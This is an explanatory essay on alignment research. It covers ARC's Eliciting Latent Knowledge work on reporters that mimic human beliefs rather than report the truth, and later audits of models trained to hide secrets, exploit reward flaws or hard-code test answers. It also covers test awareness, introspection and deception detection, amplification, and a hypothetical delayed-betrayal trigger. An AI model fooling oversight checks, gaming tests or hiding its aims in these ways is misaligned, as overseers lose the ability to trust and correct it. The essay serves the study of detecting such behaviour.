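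In a third proposal, *imitative generalisation*, developers search directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would best help them predict the video. In the worst case, the best picture contains no diamonds or thieves, only unfamiliar variables. People could use it to predict the camera image but not to say where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the program that runs our universe. People might eventually recognise themselves in it, but a training method needs an account of how they would know they had correctly matched the program to everyday things.

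### Penalties and consistency checks

Both reporters fit the labels, so the builder can instead add a penalty for a feature that the human simulator has and the direct translator lacks.

Penalizing *complexity* favors the direct translator only while the predictor is small enough. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, but that model doesn't need to grow with the predictor. The direct translator needs only a dictionary, which does grow with the predictor. If the simulator takes a million parameters and the dictionary takes ten for each of the predictor's variables, the direct translator is smaller only while the predictor has fewer than 100,000 variables. The dictionary could also become harder to write as the predictor's concepts become less like ours, such as when it represents molecules, atoms and fields instead of solid objects.

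The direct translator has a more lasting advantage in *computation*, because the predictor has already computed what happened and the translator only has to look it up, while the human simulator has to infer it from the video. Yet looking things up in a net with 10^13 variables could also take a lot of computation, and simulating the reasoning that people do in the training cases might take little. Adding very hard cases doesn't necessarily help, because both reporters might fail on them, as they might with an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less decisive than the earlier ones, and left open whether a clever choice of training cases could make the direct translator reliably faster.

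"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising a reporter for reading variables that the predictor computes late. This would penalise the human simulator, which needs the predicted video, because the predictor computes the video last. But a reporter can sometimes tell what people will believe before it can tell what is true. For example, a thief might first rig the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and then steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although the theft has not yet happened. A reporter that stops as soon as either "the diamond is safe" or "people will believe that it is safe" is certain would answer "safe" early and incur a lower penalty than the direct translator.

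Consistency checks compare answers across cases. If two cases are nearly identical but tampering is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only there looks suspicious. The breaker responds with a reporter that gives whatever answers will look consistent under the checks people apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists, since otherwise consistency would be enough to determine the truth. The computation needed to look consistent depends mostly on how people reason, so for a large enough predictor, this strategy could again take less computation than translating. They call this argument far from watertight, and some consistency check might still make honesty easier.

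### The prize contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample that ARC had listed so far. ARC then described a new counterexample to each of the main families of proposals.

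| Proposal | Why it might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward a reporter if its answers help a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's activations | True answers carry useful information about the predictor | The reporter passes information in code, through its phrasing or through made-up answers about things nobody can see |
| Penalise answers that change sharply when the predictor's state changes slightly | If a thief hides behind a screen that goes up faster each time, the human simulator's answer flips at the first attempt too quick for the camera | The predictor stores facts as sentences, so a tiny change, such as adding "not", reverses the meaning |
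| Use the reporter to change one fact inside the predictor, rerun the predictor, and see whether the new answers make sense | Changing a real state has realistic consequences | The reporter treats one spot in the predictor as a signal; the smallest change writes "imagine that the door is open" there, and the reporter simulates a person imagining it |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors, allowing only small changes between them | Translation may be easiest for the first predictor, and each update might then preserve it | A later predictor acquires a second way of forecasting, and simulating people takes less new machinery than translating it |

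Some of these counterexamples are stronger than others. A reporter can easily hide information in how it phrases an answer, so a proposal that could be defeated this way earned only an honourable mention. Once developers remove such variation and enforce consistency, the reporter needs an efficient way to encode information in a believable false account of the world. ARC considered the existence of such an encoding a substantial further assumption, and gave prizes to proposals that forced the breaker to make it.

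The game shows that low loss on checkable cases does not guarantee an honest reporter, and that nobody had found an addition to training that does. In December 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. No counterexample shows that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Training might naturally produce honest reporting, since the predictor has already done most of the computation needed to answer. Experiments that train strong models on weaker supervisors' labels are relevant to whether it does.

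### From translation to explanation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) soon turned from translating the predictor's states to explaining them. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022) describes an approach that starts with cases without tampering and explains why the camera shows a diamond in them. Part of that explanation should be that the diamond stayed in the vault. If the camera later shows a diamond for some other reason, the method flags the case, and nobody has to translate "diamond" into the predictor's terms.

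The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* applies the idea to a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Gliders are small patterns that travel across the grid. Suppose one sensor on the grid tends to fire shortly after another. A search for the reason might lead to the gliders that pass both sensors, even if the search didn't start from the concept of a glider.

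In 2025, a researcher who had left ARC that January argued that "the usual reason" is too vague. Suppose a thief sends a swarm of tiny robots to lift the diamond, and the AI shoots them down with its own swarm, so the diamond drops back into place. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that never came up in training, so the alarm might go off.

ARC's proposed remedy relies on tampering being fragile. Deleting half of an honest AI's actions may let the thief succeed, but all the cameras will show the same empty pedestal. Deleting half of a tampering AI's actions may leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing an empty pedestal. The test is known to fail when the thief is the one tampering and the AI is defending the cameras. Deleting half of the defence then produces the same contradiction, so the test flags an honest AI.

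By 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had moved most of its effort to the more basic task of estimating a network's behaviour from its weights. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) covers tampering in a footnote, which outlines a training plan. In this plan, C(M(x)) is 1 if a detector judges model M's output on input x to be catastrophic, and A(x) is 1 if the output passes the detector for an unusual reason. Developers would train M to minimise the average of max{C(M(x)), A(x)}, so that fooling the detector is penalised as much as an obvious catastrophe. In the vault example, the plan requires cameras good enough that the AI could fool them only on purpose.

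That plan needs explanations of trained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents ARC's success on untrained networks as part of the "base case" of something like a proof by induction.

Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes two bets in *Returning to ARC* (2026). The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding such an explanation for a neural network is not much harder than training the network, which he considers less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the programme fails, he thinks there is a good chance this will be clear within 6 to 12 months. ARC cannot yet fully explain even its simplest test networks, which have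 fewer than 1,500 parameters each.

Success would still leave part of the original problem unsolved. Christiano says in the comments that ARC's estimator would never report that a model is trying to take over. Overseers could instead ask how likely it is that an incident would look terrible if they investigated it, and the estimate should jump when a takeover attempt begins, unless no investigation would reveal the takeover. For that case, he writes, ARC would still have to work out how to ask about the causes of what people observe, not only the observations.

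## What evidence do indirect tests of a model's internals give?

No known training method guarantees that a model will report honestly on its own internals, so overseers have to rely on indirect evidence. In most experiments that supply this evidence, researchers build a model with a hidden property they chose, such as a secret word it must not reveal. They then check whether a detection method finds the property more often than a simple baseline does. If it does, they apply the method to ordinary models, where nobody knows the answer.

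Because the researchers know what they planted, they can count how often the method finds it and how often it misses. These counts support the claim that the method finds this sort of property in constructed models when it has been planted in this way. Extending the result to ordinary models requires assuming that properties arising in ordinary training resemble the planted ones in whatever way the method depends on. Further tests on constructed models can make this assumption more or less plausible, but they can't verify it.

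### Planted secrets

In an early example, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained probes to separate true from false answers and tested them on prompts with "Bob". They measured how much of the accuracy lost to the errors each probe recovered, from none if it matched the model's output to all if the errors did not affect it. The best method recovered 89%, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

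Christiano called this sort of transfer from easy questions to hard ones "dicey", but here it mostly worked. However, the researchers could still look up the answers to the hard questions. The errors also depended on a single cue added late in training, so the model's ordinary way of working out answers may have remained intact.

Later experiments used secrets that are less like a switch. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying they had it. One family learned from 500 personal questions, on topics such as health and lifestyle, with answers that always suited a user of one gender. After training, these models answered as if they knew the user's gender but denied knowing it. A smaller model, acting as the auditor, then tried to guess the secret.

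Interpretability tools improved the auditor's guesses about the model's secret. Readings from the same model before it learned the secret mostly did not help, so the useful signal came from the secret. But the researchers got better results by starting the model's reply with words such as "My secret is" and letting it finish the sentence, which required no access to the model's internals. This succeeded more than 90% of the time in two of the three families. The tools did worse partly because a model can refuse a question without using the knowledge it is hiding, so someone who reads its activations during the refusal may find no sign of that knowledge.

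An earlier draft of the same work reported much better results for the tools on models that gave hints about a secret word. These models had been trained only on material connected with the word, which constantly biased their activations towards it. When the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, the tools performed much less well, which suggests that the earlier results were partly a side effect of how the models had been trained.

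Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured how much the method of planting a behaviour matters. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and half from conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

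The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its runs with conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. Averaged over the tools, its success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so the difference came from the training method. On the hardest group, the investigator did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with conversation alone.

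Sometimes a tool produced the right clue, but the investigator failed to use it. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. A tool found activity related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which of their constructions most resembles a future model with a hidden aim of its own. They suspect that all of them may be too easy, because such narrow training changes a small, readable part of a network, while an aim that developed throughout training might be more spread out.

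### Turning activations into text

A probe answers one question, which its makers chose in advance. Overseers often don't know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that puts activations into ordinary English without a question. The developers, at the AI company Anthropic, trained two modified copies of the model under study:

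1. The first copy receives an activation and writes a short description of it.
2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation.
3. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

The reconstructions scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect. The descriptions therefore carry a lot of information about the activations, but they could still be false when read as ordinary English, because the two copies could have developed a private code. To check for one, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code.

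False statements are a more serious problem. Some statements in a description are about the text the model was reading, so anyone can check them, and a substantial share were wrong. One description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were right more often than isolated ones. The researchers use these two patterns as rules of thumb for statements about what the model is thinking, but they could only measure how well the rules work on statements about the text.

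One success involved a fault that nobody had planted. An early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, which suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. From this, the researchers guessed that the training data contained foreign-language conversations in which someone had translated only the user's half into English, and they found such conversations when they searched the data. This confirmed where the fault came from, but not every detail of what the descriptions attributed to the model.

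The tool has also had a harder test, on a model with a planted motive. Researchers had trained this model to exploit 47 supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. The tool helped AI auditors discover the underlying motive, but most attempts still failed. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors without access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool and in less than 3% without it.

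The test was easier than a natural case in one respect. The researchers read activations from a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a representation of the scoring flaws. Versions of the tool trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motive. With an ordinary model, nobody would know in advance which layer to read.

Other tools, called activation oracles, are models that answer plain-English questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced them and tested them on models that had not appeared in their training. The wording of a question can suggest an answer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording it could change the accuracy of their own oracles by about ten percentage points. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training on the activations of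 secret-keeping models can leave an oracle with blind spots for particular concepts rather than make it a better specialist. An oracle's stated confidence also needs testing. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tests it with secret words because each has an exact right answer.

### Does the model think it is in a test?

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in real use, so overseers want to know whether it recognises a test. They can count how often it mentions being in one, but the count may mislead. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite figures from the UK's AI Security Institute on two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being in a test in 11.0% of cases, and Opus 4.6 in 2.3%. But when the institute asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified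 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Even those answers don't show what a model had recognised earlier, because the question may prompt it to look for signs of a test.

Anthropic applied its activation-to-text tool to this problem. The descriptions indicated awareness of a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations with users. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say plainly that they cannot compare such readings with ground truth, since nobody can observe what the model believes. They instead changed things that ought to change the belief:

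- They compared tests with real use, and found more signs of awareness in tests.
- They pushed the model's activations towards or away from a pattern associated with being in a test, and the readings rose and fell accordingly.
- They rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic, and the readings fell or stayed the same.

These results support the claim that the readings tend to rise when the model has more reason to suspect a test. They do not show that a reading of 26% means the model suspects a test 26% of the time. The tool may also partly detect the *topic* of testing, since all three changes affect how test-like the material is as well as what the model might believe about it. The tool flagged two of fifty transcripts from Anthropic's own use of its coding assistant, and both were conversations about designing tests.

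Donnelly and colleagues tried to create the missing ground truth. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model, on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of AI models that add the sign "§" to a reply whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training made the model discuss tests less often in its written reasoning, though it did not stop entirely. They then used the sign to label each reply. It appeared in replies to 99.7% of questions from a multiple-choice exam and in 14.8% of real users' conversations. On a set of harmful requests, it appeared 5.0% of the time, but 94.3% when the instructions announced a test.

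The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations that came before it. They used ten probes, 22 readings from a method that translates activations into likely words, and activation oracles. They built all of these on the original model so that no information about the sign could leak into them. None predicted the sign reliably.

The results suggest that current methods miss the model's awareness of tests, even in a case that Donnelly and colleagues consider easy. But the sign may not mark awareness. The model may have learned to add it to anything that looks like an exam question, without representing that it is being tested. The effect of announcing a test is evidence against this explanation, but doesn't rule it out for replies where nobody announced one. So the claim that the constructed label tracks awareness needs separate evidence. The comparison also left out Anthropic's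 activation-to-text tool, which might have done better or worse.

### Asking the model about its own state

The easiest way to learn about a model's internals is to ask it, but training shapes the answers. Petruzella (2025) calls this the credibility trap in *The Inconsistency Critique*. If developers train a system to deny having inner experiences, its denials may be mere compliance. The same doubt applies if they train it to claim such experiences or to express uncertainty about them. Petruzella writes about consciousness, but the problem is just as great for a model's statements about its aims.

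Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found a way to check at least some self-reports. The method is to put something into the model's activations and see whether the model notices:

1. Record the activations when someone asks the model about a word, such as "dust", and subtract the average for other words. What remains is a pattern that stands for the concept.
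2. Tell the model that researchers may insert a thought, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the pattern to the activations while the model answers. In control trials, add nothing.
4. Count a success only if the model reports an inserted thought before naming the concept, and then names it correctly.

The order in that last step matters because the inserted pattern makes the model more likely to say the word. A model that says "dust" and then remarks on it could just be reading its own reply. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best settings, and it never reported an inserted thought in 100 control trials.

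A simpler explanation is that the disturbance makes a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. Lindsey tested this with unrelated questions whose answer is "no" and found no increase in "yes" answers. The explanation was right for a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, at first measured up to 97.3% accuracy at detecting inserted concepts. But the insertion raised the model's score for "yes" by 3.19 on the question about thoughts and by 3.22 on factual questions, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found the same shift toward "yes" in small models under all 40 settings tested.

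Hahami and colleagues then ran a test in which a drift towards "yes" couldn't help the model. They inserted a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. It was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. So even this small model's answers to this question depended on what had happened inside it, although its earlier "yes" answers had been worthless as evidence.

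Training and instructions strongly affect what models report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues gave a Qwen model a document arguing that AI systems can introspect.

| Study | Model and condition | Insertions reported | False alarms |
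| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20%, with the right concept | 0 in 100 trials |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma3-27B before assistant training | About 40% | 42.3% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma3-27B after assistant training | 10.8% | 0% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | The same, with its tendency to refuse removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
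| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | A Qwen model with 32 billion weights, before and after reading the document | 0.3%, then 39.9% | Up by 0.6% |

Before assistant training, Gemma reported inserted thoughts about equally often whether or not researchers had inserted any. Training made its reports informative but also suppressed many correct ones, which came back when researchers removed the model's tendency to refuse. This is a measured example of the credibility trap, which the researchers could partly escape because they knew what they had inserted.

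Models also notice an insertion more easily than they identify it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that models often detect an insertion but name the wrong concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured how much information a model's answers gave about which of nine concepts they had inserted. The document raised this from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. If the nine concepts were equally likely, a model that always identified the right one would score about 3.17 bits.

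Even a low false-alarm rate can make most "yes" answers wrong when the state being detected is rare. With no false alarms in 100 trials, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3%. Below that rate, at least 87% of the model's "yes" answers are correct if researchers insert a thought in half of all trials and the model detects 20% of them. But suppose overseers ask about a state that occurs in one conversation in a thousand. Among a million conversations, the same detection rate gives 200 correct reports, while a 3% false-alarm rate gives about 30,000 false ones, so less than 1% of "yes" answers would be correct. A "no" is weak evidence in either case, because the model misses four insertions in five.

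Even these figures hold only if the detection rate carries over to natural states. Lindsey warns that insertion puts a model in a situation unlike any in its training or use. An inserted concept such as "dust" is unrelated to the conversation, and the model may detect it because it doesn't fit. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma has components that respond to many kinds of disturbance and switch off other components that would produce a default "no". An aim that a model acquired in training would be part of its normal processing, so it might cause no disturbance for the model to detect.

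Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that a model's report can depend on its internal state and still be false. Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey also inserted the concept of bread into the activations from before that word, the model answered that it had meant to write it. This answer depended on the model's earlier activations, but it was false because Lindsey had inserted both the word and the concept.

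### Why it is hard to find certain examples of deception

For overseers, the most important use of these methods would be to detect a model that is deliberately misleading them. To test a detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't have enough such examples. The paper defines deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome, so every label includes a claim about what the model believes and wants.

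Some misleading behaviour is only a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without thinking about its owner's beliefs. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything either. Researchers can investigate by changing the circumstances, such as by checking whether the dog stops whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, but each case takes careful work.

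Role-play causes another difficulty. In one widely used test, the instructions cast the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that the documents were safe, but also described its own ramrod posture and unwavering gaze, as if writing a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such instructions, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. If the model took the exchange for fiction, it was not trying to deceive anyone.

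Instructions can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. A researcher who labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie would probably be wrong. By contrast, Gemini almost always dropped the characters from the role-play test as soon as someone told it to stop.

Researchers can usually guess an animal's motive, which helps them infer its beliefs. If a dog wants food, its behaviour shows where it thinks the food is. A language model's beliefs and aims are both uncertain, so many combinations of them fit the same behaviour. There may not always be a fact about which combination is right. Smith and colleagues, who adopt Dennett's view of belief, accept that several attributions may predict a model's behaviour equally well.

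The problem remains with constructed models. Developers can train a model on documents that assert a falsehood, but they still have to find out whether the model came to believe it, and they face the same questions about role-play and context. If they also train the model to hide the belief, they lose the easiest way of checking for it. Cywiński's gender models partly solve this, because the hidden knowledge still affects their advice, but this works only for beliefs that affect behaviour in ways researchers can recognise.

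Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on reflexes and role-play might work well on a model that is scheming against its developers. They argue that nobody could currently show that it did, and that overseers will want evidence before they stop a costly deployment because of an alarm.

Labels can come from the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, labeling the case as deceptive is fairly safe. But a detector trained on such cases may detect only deception that the model writes about, and its training data will label every other case of deception as honest. Similarly, if a model stops writing that it suspects a test, overseers can't tell from its written reasoning alone whether it has stopped suspecting one or only stopped mentioning it.

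## How does amplification deal with questions nobody can check?

Indirect tests leave overseers less well informed than the model they are judging. Amplification is meant to fix this by giving a person enough capable assistants that together they know at least as much as the model. If this worked, overseers would not need a separate test for each claim about the model's internals, because they would know whatever the model knew.

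### The training loop

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed amplification for tasks that are too complicated for a person to demonstrate or judge directly. One round goes as follows:

1. A person takes a hard question and splits it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the hard question.
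4. Developers train a new model to give the combined answer directly, without any splitting. Researchers call this step distillation.

The new model then replaces the old one, and the next round starts with harder questions. Suppose every question splits into three and the initial model can answer only what a person could answer alone. After one round, the model imitates a person with three such helpers. After two, it imitates a person whose three helpers each have three helpers. After ten rounds, a single answer from the model takes the place of a tree with 3^10 = 59,049 questions at its bottom level, although nobody worked through more than one level at a time.

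The training signal comes entirely from the person's combined answers, so the method needs no outside measure of success. This makes it attractive for questions whose answers nobody knows. The 2018 experiments showed that the loop could efficiently learn complex behaviour in "algorithmic environments", but the tasks in those environments are very different from questions about a model's knowledge.

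*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the hoped-for result of amplification as a "virtuous circle", but the method has limits. Christiano told the podcast host Daniel Filan in December 2021 that tracing the training backwards breaks the hardest task down into pieces that a person could do unaided. Some tasks break down easily. For example, if people can recognise a good answer, a large enough crowd can find it by trying candidates. Amplification has trouble with questions that can't be broken down completely.

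### A question about tampering

In the SmartVault thought experiment of Christiano and colleagues, overseers might ask whether a certain component of the predictor responds to tampering with the camera. A person could split the question like this:

| Question | Who can answer it |
| --- | --- |
| 1. In which of 1,000 recorded cases was the component active? | A program that reads the stored activations |
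| 2a. In which cases does the picture look wrong? | A person who watches the videos |
| **2b. Where the picture looks right, did someone tamper with the camera anyway?** | **Nobody, if the tampering is good enough** |
| 3. How does the predicted video change when engineers switch the component off? | A program that reruns the predictor |

Suppose the component was active in all 40 cases where the picture looked wrong and in none of the other 960. It may respond to tampering or to pictures that would look wrong to a person. These explanations imply different results for the 1,000 cases only if some of the 960 involved flawless tampering, and question 2b is whether any did.

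The person can split 2b further by asking whether the AI sent a signal to the camera and how strong the signal was. Both answers can be checked, but somebody still has to judge whether a 3-volt pulse on a certain wire would freeze the picture. If ordinary electronics explains the effect, further splitting will eventually settle that question. If the predictor learned the effect from millions of recordings and no person knows about it, further questions will either fail to address the effect or ask about it again, and the person has to guess. Asking another copy of the model doesn't help, because the copy was trained on question trees that ended in the same kind of guess. Distillation then trains the next model on the guess as if it were an answer.

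One could declare the guess correct by definition, as in the oversight protocols Zhang and colleagues describe, where human judgements define what is correct. That makes sense for questions of taste, but here it would replace a question about the camera with a question about the person's opinion of it.

Even a tree of subquestions that people can check one by one can mislead. Each step may look sound although the whole argument contains a flaw that nobody can feasibly find. Researchers first studied this problem in debate.

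### Informed oversight

An overseer can be more capable than an AI in general and still lack a fact that the AI has. Suppose an AI has to write an original novel and copies most of it from an obscure book. The overseer may be an excellent critic, but would have to search every book ever printed to notice the copying. Christiano calls the task of closing such gaps the informed oversight problem.

The LessWrong contributor jessicat (2016) stated the problem more formally in *Informed oversight*. A strong agent B oversees a weaker agent A and wants A to do well by some measure U. A produces an output y and receives the reward B(y), which is B's estimate of U(y). The arrangement works if the estimate is *efficient* relative to A, meaning that A cannot predict which way B will be wrong. The plagiarist can predict this, because it knows the critic will overrate the copied novel.

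Checking each output more carefully would help, but in the SmartVault case it would raise question 2b again. In 2019 Christiano proposed looking for one general property of the overseer instead.

### Universality

Roughly, an overseer is *universal* for a computation if it knows everything that anyone could reasonably attribute to that computation. We can ask the overseer what it believes, but we have to interpret an arbitrary computation to find out what it believes, and there are several ways to do so. If a program prints 1 when given the number 113,327 and would have printed 0 if the number had been composite, we might say that it knows the number is prime. We might also assume that a chess program wants to win and work out what it must believe about the position. If we assumed instead that it wants to play like a human, we would attribute different beliefs to it.

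Christiano requires a universal overseer to be better informed than the computation under every reasonable method of attributing beliefs to it. This cleverly avoids the dispute over what belief is, because the overseer has to match whatever beliefs a representationalist or an interpretationist would find in the predictor.

"Better informed" also needs a definition. We can't require the overseer to be closer to the truth on every question, because even learning a true fact makes some estimates worse. Someone who learns that a thief entered the building will worry more about the diamond, even if it is perfectly safe. Christiano therefore defined the term by whom we would trust. Let E stand for our own expectations, E_A for the overseer's, and E_C for the ones that some method attributes to the computation. The overseer *dominates* the computation if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitable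 piece of information Φ about E_A and E_C,

E[X | Φ] = E[E_A[X] | Φ].

Suppose we learn that the overseer puts the chance of tampering at 90%, while the beliefs attributed to the predictor imply a chance of 10%. If the overseer dominates the predictor, our own estimate should be 90%.

We can show in a few lines that such an overseer gives us informed oversight. Suppose the AI's reward for a plan a is E_A[U(a)], the overseer's estimate of how good the plan is. If the AI chooses plan a₁ over plan a₂, the overseer must expect a₁ to be at least as good. We trust the overseer's estimates over the AI's and our own, so we must expect the same. This doesn't require anyone to test whether a component responds to tampering. If the predictor knows in any reasonable sense that a plan rigs the camera, the overseer knows it too and gives the plan a low score.

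The argument replaces many untestable claims with one, that the overseer is universal. Spot checks can't establish this, because they only cover questions whose answers can be checked. Overseers would need a theoretical reason to believe it, and Christiano sketched what one might look like. Suppose training selects a program because it predicts well, and the program reasons from rules such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". An overseer with the training data can work out how well each rule explains the data, conclude that the rules are probably true, and follow the same reasoning to the same conclusions.

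A program that reasons in an unfamiliar way is harder to match. Its beliefs might be entries in a large table of numbers, filled in by a procedure no person would have thought of. The procedure may work even though nobody can explain why, and an explanation might be much harder to find than the procedure was. The overseer would have to learn from the program's track record what the numbers stand for and whether to trust them. Christiano was cautiously optimistic that an ideal reasoner could do this. He did not think any of the practical versions he listed, including amplification combined with interpretability tools, was plausibly universal without some further mechanism.

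### What counts as a reasonable attribution?

Universality depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable". Christiano's rule of thumb is that a method of attributing beliefs must not do the hard work itself. A program that answers "yes" to everything will answer "yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but it would be silly to say it knows the theorem. The unrestricted mappings that find any algorithm in any network break the same rule.

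A program that simulates every atom in a room where Alice and Bob are talking is a difficult in-between case, because it is unclear whether the program knows that Alice is unhappy. If it does, a universal overseer has to translate from atoms to people and their moods, which is the same translation problem as in the SmartVault. If it doesn't, an overseer can count as universal and still miss that Alice is unhappy, or that a predictor which tracks only atoms has forecast a rigged camera. A strict standard for attributing knowledge therefore makes universality easier to achieve but less useful. Christiano called his definition preliminary and said that deciding what knowledge to attribute was its largest source of informality.

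Universality also covers only what an AI knows now. An AI might follow the rule "behave well until someone factors RSA-2048", a 617-digit number that nobody has yet factored. During training, it might have no thought of future betrayal that anyone could attribute to it. Christiano suggested a separate search for situations in which such an AI would misbehave. The searcher could describe a situation ("someone has factored the number") without producing the factors. Evan Hubinger raised a related worry that training might work out a harmful strategy and store only the resulting responses in the weights, like entries in a lookup table. The finished model would then not contain the reasoning, so the overseer would have to be universal for the whole training process.

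### Knowledge that amplification never produces

In 2020 Christiano wrote that he doubted that either amplification or debate alone could solve alignment at every level of capability. He expected amplification to eventually run into inaccessible information, which overseers can neither check nor obtain by training on what they can check. A distilled model will not acquire knowledge that the tree never produces.

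He later gave Filan the example of the Eiffel Tower's height, which does not break down into easier and easier questions because at some point somebody has to go and look. Neural networks absorb huge numbers of such facts in training. A large enough group of people could in principle read all the training data and draw their own conclusions, but amplification needs subtasks that the trained model can also do. A model that can state the tower's height can't necessarily find the article it learned the height from. The tree might need a branch as large as the entire training set to recover that one fact.

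People also have knowledge that they can't justify step by step. Someone may sense that one tower of cards is more stable than another but can offer little evidence beyond the fact that such hunches have usually been right. Christiano worried most about models that have a lot of this kind of knowledge.

The cryptographer Wei Dai asked Christiano for examples of knowledge that amplification would never produce. Christiano replied with a case in which someone asks an amplified system which action would best help them flourish in the long run. The only missing information that matters is how good a position each action would put them in. That depends on which technologies are valuable, what is happening politically, and whether someone is manipulating the person or their surroundings. The answers may depend on features inside models that are known to work only through trial and error, and that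 overseers cannot extract. Christiano added that he might have misunderstood the question. His reply only partly meets Dai's request, because it names kinds of knowledge rather than a particular fact. Question 2b is closer to what Dai wanted.

Christiano did not think the problem was specific to amplification, since he knew of no approach that made progress on it. He still called amplification by far the best concrete strategy to scale up. Others had doubted the whole scheme from the start. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* objects that no concrete version seems to make all the parts work at once, because solving one difficulty tends to make another worse.

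### Imitative generalisation

A month after that pessimistic assessment, Christiano proposed a way to give people what the data had taught. In imitative generalisation, which later reappeared among the SmartVault proposals, developers search for instructions z that people could use to make predictions. Given a collection of past cases, each with an input x and a known outcome y, they choose the z that maximises

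log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z).

Both probabilities are human judgements, or a model's imitation of them. P(z) is how plausible people find the instructions before they see the data. P(y | x, z) is how likely they would think the outcome is if they assumed the instructions were true. They only need to look at one case at a time.

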